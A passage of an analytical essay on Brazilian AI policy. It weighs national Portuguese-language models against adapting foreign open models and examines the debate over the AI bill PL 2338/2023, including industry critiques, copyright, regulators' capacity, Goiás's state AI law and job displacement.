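Supporters of national models base part of their case on language. *Brazil Debates the Future of Portuguese-Language Artificial Intelligence at Seminar* (2025), by the national scientific computing laboratory (LNCC), describes a meeting in Brasília where researchers, officials and business leaders agreed that Brazil urgently needed systems that understood its Portuguese and its culture. LNCC noted that the best AI tools worked much better in English. The science ministry also wants models for schools that respect the cultural and social differences between Brazil's regions. Siqueira named three national models in his presentation to the Senate: Carcará, SoberanIA and Maritaca.

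Other supporters are more concerned with who holds power. In an essay on AI and development, the economist Gustavo Souto de Noronha argues that access to AI does not guarantee sovereignty, because a country can become an "algorithmic colony" that supplies data, energy and badly paid labour but imports the systems that make the decisions. On this view, a foreign model would be a problem even if its Portuguese were perfect, because people elsewhere would have decided what it should refuse, recommend or treat as normal.

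The main objection to training a large model is cost. Telma Soares told Borges that it would take billions in investment and computing infrastructure that is not feasible in the short term. CEIA therefore prefers to adapt open models such as LLaMA, DeepSeek and Mistral, choosing whichever works best for each project. They come from the United States, China and France, so the centre doesn't depend on any one country. Telma Soares said customising these models was enough to fit them to Brazilian conditions.

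Foreign models also improve quickly, and Google has already replaced the family GAIA is built on. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 a rating of 1451 on a public leaderboard, against 1366 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. By the standard formula for such ratings, users would prefer the newer model's answer about 62% of the time. The leaderboard doesn't measure Portuguese in particular, but an improvement that large probably outweighs what GAIA gained from 13 billion tokens of Portuguese text. A team that adapts models can move to the new base and repeat a few days of training, but the decision to switch is much harder for a team that has spent several years and a billion reais on its own model.

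The evidence favours adapting existing models for most practical work. GAIA's scores suggest that Gemma 3 had already learned most of what a model of its size could learn from general Portuguese text, so Brazilian developers would probably gain more from specialised material, such as court rulings or public health records. Franco told Strickland and Borges that a model can understand Portuguese without understanding Brazilian law, public services or consumers. He also warned that a national model would not automatically be safer or more efficient.

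Adaptation leaves Brazil exposed to the risk that Google, Meta or DeepSeek could stop publishing new models. Models already downloaded are hard to take back, so Brazil would keep its current tools, but it would fall behind as the rest of the world moved on. Training small models from scratch would be a reasonable precaution, since it would keep the necessary skills in the country for far less than a large model costs. Araújo comes close to this view. He calls total self-sufficiency an illusion and says that Brazil can realistically have models adjusted to Portuguese, data under national control, the ability to audit and regulate, and people who know how to do the work.

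Telma Soares applies similar reasoning to data centres. She told Borges that Brazil had grown largely by supplying commodities, and that building data centres for their own sake could make it the supplier of another commodity. A foreign company could use Brazilian land and electricity to run foreign models and leave behind little except construction work and a few maintenance jobs. She wants the investment to bring training, technology transfer and software developed in Brazil.

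Anderson Soares may not share all of her arguments. In 2021 he argued for a publicly funded, shared computer, which would suit either approach, since a university can use the same GPUs to adapt a foreign model or to train a small one from scratch.

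## His views on regulation and on AI's risks

Soares is not listed as a speaker at any of seven hearings that the Senate's AI committee held in October and November 2023, at the Senate's hearing on the PBIA in October 2025, or at the Chamber's seminar on the bill in Goiânia the following month. He may have spoken at one of the other hearings the committee held in 2023 and 2024. One of the 2023 hearings was about universities and research, but nobody from UFG spoke at it, according to Senado Federal's *6ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023).

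His colleague Telma Soares spoke for UFG at the Chamber's hearing of 19 August 2025. The hearing covered AI infrastructure, public funding and regulatory sandboxes, according to Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025), in *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*. Abinee's *Informativo Semanal Agenda do Congresso Nacional* (2025) reported that in April 2025 a senator from Goiás proposed inviting another colleague, Celso Camilo, one of GAIA's coordinators, to a hearing on a separate bill about AI data centres. Camilo may not have spoken there.

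Eliomar Araújo de Lima, a professor and coordinator at CEIA, criticised PL 2338/2023 in detail at the Goiânia seminar on 7 November 2025. Carneiro and Fernandes (2025), two of the Chamber's legislative consultants, summarised his talk in *Informação Técnica*. Soares does not necessarily share Lima's views.

### Data and copyright

Soares's own comments on regulation appeared in O Popular's *Professor da UFG integra comitê sobre conduta de dados em inteligência artificial* in 2021, two years before PL 2338/2023. They show his general worries about regulation, but not what he thinks of the bill.

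Soares worried most about access to data. He objected to a provision of Law 14.129, a 2021 law on digital government. The provision, Paragraph 3 of Article 29, would have introduced charges for using public data that people can obtain under freedom-of-information rules. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, as Soares wanted. Soares's argument is strong for public data, because taxpayers have already paid for it and a charge would hurt small companies most.

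The argument is weaker for books and newspapers, whose publishers earn their income by selling them. Soares did not say in that interview whether AI developers should pay copyright holders, as the bill's copyright chapter would require.

Several speakers in Goiânia attacked that chapter. Rodolfo Fücher, vice-president of the software industry association ABES, said that Article 62 would make AI development in Brazil unviable, because developers can't list and license every item they train on. Gabriela Farina, a public policy manager at OpenAI, said the text could hold back the training of Brazilian models. Lima wanted to know which datasets developers had used, but said that tracing the data in fine detail was still a long way off.

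Even a small developer can disclose what data it used, as the Tucano 2 team did by publishing its training data. Finding and paying the owner of every text is much harder, especially when nobody knows who the owner is. According to Rodrigues and colleagues, speakers at the Chamber's hearings suggested some cheaper arrangements. Developers could pay only for commercial use, or publishers could opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website automated programs should not access. An opt-out would suit developers, but it would do little for authors whose work is already in a training set.

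### Lima's case against the bill

Lima judged that the bill "protects well but innovates little". He wanted a leaner law built around guidelines, and predicted that the bill as it stood would lead Brazil to use more imported AI and develop less of its own.

His most persuasive argument is that the bill holds small, medium and large businesses to the same standard, although most Brazilian businesses are small. If testing, documentation and legal advice for a high-risk system cost R$300,000, a start-up with revenue of R$1 million would spend 30% of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of R$1 billion would spend 0.03%. The bill is meant to restrain powerful companies, but this difference could protect them from smaller competitors.

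The sandboxes and simplified regimes in Senator Gomes's draft partly address this, but Lima asked for more detail on how the sandbox would work. He also pointed out that Brazil has no independent bodies to certify AI systems, which would add to the cost and time of development.

He also worried that the bill's definition of AI was so broad that companies would struggle to plan. A shop that forecasts its sales with ordinary statistical software might need a lawyer to find out whether the law applies. Most such systems would be little affected, because the bill puts few duties on low-risk uses. The definition matters more for a bank or hospital that has used simple scoring formulas for years, because those formulas might now be classed as high-risk systems.

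Lima's own proposal for sorting systems by risk is less convincing. He suggested objective criteria such as technology readiness levels, a scale that runs from basic research to a system proven in regular use. Joel Matos of the Euvaldo Lodi Institute, an industry body, made the same suggestion. The scale measures how finished a technology is, not how much harm it can do. A face recognition system that the police use every day is more mature than a laboratory prototype and also more likely to lead to the wrong person being jailed. Readiness levels could help decide when duties begin, but the draft's research exemption already does that.

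Lima also said the level of risk should be set afterwards. This could work for a shopping assistant, whose mistakes are easy to fix. It would be a poor rule for a system that decides on welfare benefits, because a family could go without food for months before anyone classified the system as risky.

He said that the bill's explanation requirements could be hard to meet with deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. A deep learning system combines millions or billions of numbers to reach a result, and its developers often can't tell which fact about a person led to a decision. He preferred traceability, which generally means keeping records of the data, model version and settings behind a result. These records would be more useful to an auditor than to someone refused a loan, who needs to know whether the reason was her income, her address or a mistake in her file. If nobody can explain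 a decision that important, the lender may have to use a simpler model.

Lima wanted the law to define "non-discriminatory" in a way developers could apply. The request is reasonable because common measures of fairness can conflict. If two groups repay loans at different rates, for example, a bank usually can't both approve the same share of applicants from each group and make the same proportion of mistakes about each. Developers would need to know which measure the regulator will use.

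He thought banning real-time biometrics in public places could restrict the development of computer vision, which lets software interpret images. The effect would probably be small, because the ban covers only systems that identify people. CEIA's systems for assessing damaged cars and guiding driverless vehicles don't need to identify anyone. The ban would seriously hinder a start-up that wanted to sell live face recognition to shopping centres, as it is intended to.

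Lima also warned that too much bureaucracy could drive talented people abroad. Brazil has no general AI law yet, so engineers who have already taken foreign jobs did so for other reasons, such as pay. The bill could add to the problem, but higher salaries and more research funding would probably do more to keep people than a shorter bill.

Other speakers at the seminar mostly agreed with Lima. Matos listed nine objections, including that companies would have to publish their impact assessments in full and that compulsory human supervision would make automation unviable. Gomes's draft already has exceptions that deal with at least these two.

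The bill creates duties and lets sector regulators relax them. Fücher would instead start with no duties and let those regulators add them where needed. His approach would spare the makers of harmless products a lot of paperwork, but people would have no specific protection in a sector whose regulator was slow or short of staff.

Three of the seminar's five main speakers came from business associations or industry bodies, one from OpenAI and one from CEIA. None represented consumers, artists or digital rights groups. Their agreement therefore shows what people who build and sell AI dislike about the bill, but does not show what experts in general think. OpenAI opposes parts of the bill, although Lima expects the bill to favour large companies. Both could be right if the bill raised costs for everyone but hurt small companies more.

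### Whether rules slow innovation

Supporters of the bill argue that Brazil can have both protection and innovation. Rodrigues and colleagues, who followed the Chamber's 2025 hearings, write that clear rules increase public trust, reduce legal uncertainty and encourage investment. A hospital, for example, may hesitate to buy a diagnostic tool if nobody knows who pays when it misses a tumour. A law that settled this question could help the start-up that makes the tool.

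Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights organisation, published the study. Bruno Bioni, a director of the organisation, belonged to the commission of jurists that drafted the bill, although the study states that it doesn't express the organisation's position. The study classifies speakers and analyses what they said, so it is good evidence of the arguments at the hearings, but it did not measure what happened to investment after a country passed an AI law.

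Fücher made the opposing claim that Europe's rigid model had driven investment away, and he preferred the more flexible approaches of the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. His claim has a similar weakness, because the United States was well ahead of Europe in technology investment long before the EU had an AI law. The United States also has larger capital markets and most of the biggest technology companies, so a simple comparison is weak evidence of the effect of regulation.

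Laura Schertel Mendes, the law professor who was the commission's rapporteur, argued for regulation in the Senate in October 2023. According to Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), she said that people make AI systems and that these systems fail as people do, so the law has to provide ways to correct their errors. One of her examples was Amazon's recruitment tool, which learned from past hiring and favoured men.

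She also said, citing research by Pablo Nunes, that 90% of the people arrested in Brazil through face recognition were black. The figure would be more informative alongside the share of black people among those arrested by other means. Even so, a wrongful arrest does serious harm, and the victim can't avoid it by choosing another product. Competition between companies won't fix this kind of error, which is a good reason for binding rules on it.

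Mendes said that the rules for a spam filter should be lighter than those for a system that can lead to someone's arrest. Researchers who feared the bill wanted something similar. At the hearing on universities, Antonio Rocha of the Fluminense Federal University said that the law should restrict particular applications, not the development of methods, because the same method can be acceptable in medicine and unacceptable in commerce. He warned that Brazil would otherwise keep paying royalties for foreign technology. The later research exemption covers much of what he wanted, but it does not cover tests in real conditions.

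Other changes have brought the bill closer to what its critics wanted. In October 2023 Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac, an institute for competition and consumer studies, objected that it gave people the same rights whatever a system's level of risk, according to Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). A year later Gomes confined two of those rights to high-risk systems. People who want strict rules could fairly say that legislators have already conceded a good deal for the sake of innovation.

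Both sides say they want legal certainty. Lima thinks the bill would reduce it because companies would have to deal with several regulators and interpret vague terms. Miriam Wimmer, a director of the data protection authority ANPD, told senators that Brazil's data protection law already works through one central authority alongside the sector regulators. In Senado Federal's *9ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), she argued that a central authority reduces overlaps and conflicting interpretations, and proposed a permanent forum where regulators can agree on a common approach. Her agency stood to gain powers from this arrangement, but she said the agency would need to be strengthened first.

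Funding for regulation could therefore matter as much as the wording of the law. The PBIA sets aside R$103 million to support AI regulation and governance, according to Senado Federal's *27ª Reunião da Comissão de Ciência, Tecnologia, Inovação e Informática* (2025). That is less than 0.5% of the plan's R$23 billion, though regulators also have their own budgets. If regulators lack the staff to write clear rules quickly, companies will have to guess what the law requires, and Lima's fears are more likely to come true.

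Regulation is also unlikely to be the main obstacle for most companies. Bruno Jorge Soares, a manager at the industrial development agency ABDI and not to be confused with Anderson Soares, said that only about 2% of Brazilian industrial companies had reached Industry 4.0, in which factories use connected machines and AI. In Senado Federal's *14ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), he says that many still had to organise their data and that the law needed a strong programme of financial support. Telma Soares has described the same problem among CEIA's clients. A lighter bill would not solve that problem, though bad rules could still hurt the few companies ready to build AI products.

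### Goiás's own law

Goiás has its own AI law, Complementary Law 205/2025. Lima began his talk in Goiânia by citing it as an example of the state's pioneering role. Piauí has also legislated on AI, and speakers at the Chamber's hearings mentioned it as a model. Rodrigues and colleagues list the relation between federal and state policies among the subjects the Senate had not explored in depth.

A state law can only be a partial alternative to PL 2338/2023, because Brazil's constitution reserves civil, criminal, labour and data protection law for the federal government. Goiás can fund research, change what its schools teach and set conditions for the AI that its own agencies buy. It can't decide whether a developer has to pay a newspaper for training data, or who is liable when a private hospital's system makes a mistake. Congress would still have to settle those questions, which are the ones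 that most worry developers.

### Jobs and other risks

In 2021, Soares discussed unemployment more directly than any other risk. He told O Popular that the world was going through a new industrial revolution that would eliminate many jobs and create others, and that governments needed policies to deal with the change.

He gave the example of bus conductors who lost their jobs to electronic turnstiles. He asked whether anyone had taken the trouble to retrain them, and said that Brazil had to show it was organised enough to soften the effects of the revolution.

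The conductors lost their jobs because the turnstiles worked as their buyers wanted, so rules that require testing, explanations and human review would not have helped them. PL 2338/2023 treats AI that helps to hire, promote or dismiss people as high-risk, but that provision covers unfair decisions about individual workers and would not stop a company from replacing all its conductors with a machine.

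Soares's concern for displaced workers is in tension with one of the industry's objections to the bill. Fücher called the bill's approach to work and income outdated, and worried that courts could order companies to soften AI's effects on workers. Soares asked for policies without saying who should pay for them. Public retraining programmes would satisfy him without putting new duties on employers, so he could consistently agree with Fücher about the bill and still want more help for these workers.

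He also pointed out that Brazil had high unemployment and a "colossal" shortage of technology professionals. He said many of CEIA's client companies had moved to Goiás to be near the centre, which was creating jobs. But most of these jobs are not for displaced workers. A fifty-year-old conductor is unlikely to win one of the AI degree's 40 places, and a year of specialised study is open only to graduates. CEIA's training helps with the shortage of specialists, but displaced workers would need shorter, more basic courses and probably some income while they studied.

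Soares's 2026 argument that technological revolutions raise productivity is compatible with what he said in 2021. Higher productivity can fund retraining, but the gains go first to the companies that buy the machines, and passing some of those gains on to the people who lose their jobs takes deliberate policy.

In the same O Popular article, Edson Prestes, a professor at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul, warns about fake news, which he calls a clear violation of human rights. Soares talks about jobs, data and training, and does not mention deepfakes, catastrophic risk or loss of control over AI. He gave the interview more than a year before ChatGPT came out, when few people in Brazil were discussing those dangers, so his silence is very weak evidence of what he thinks about them now.
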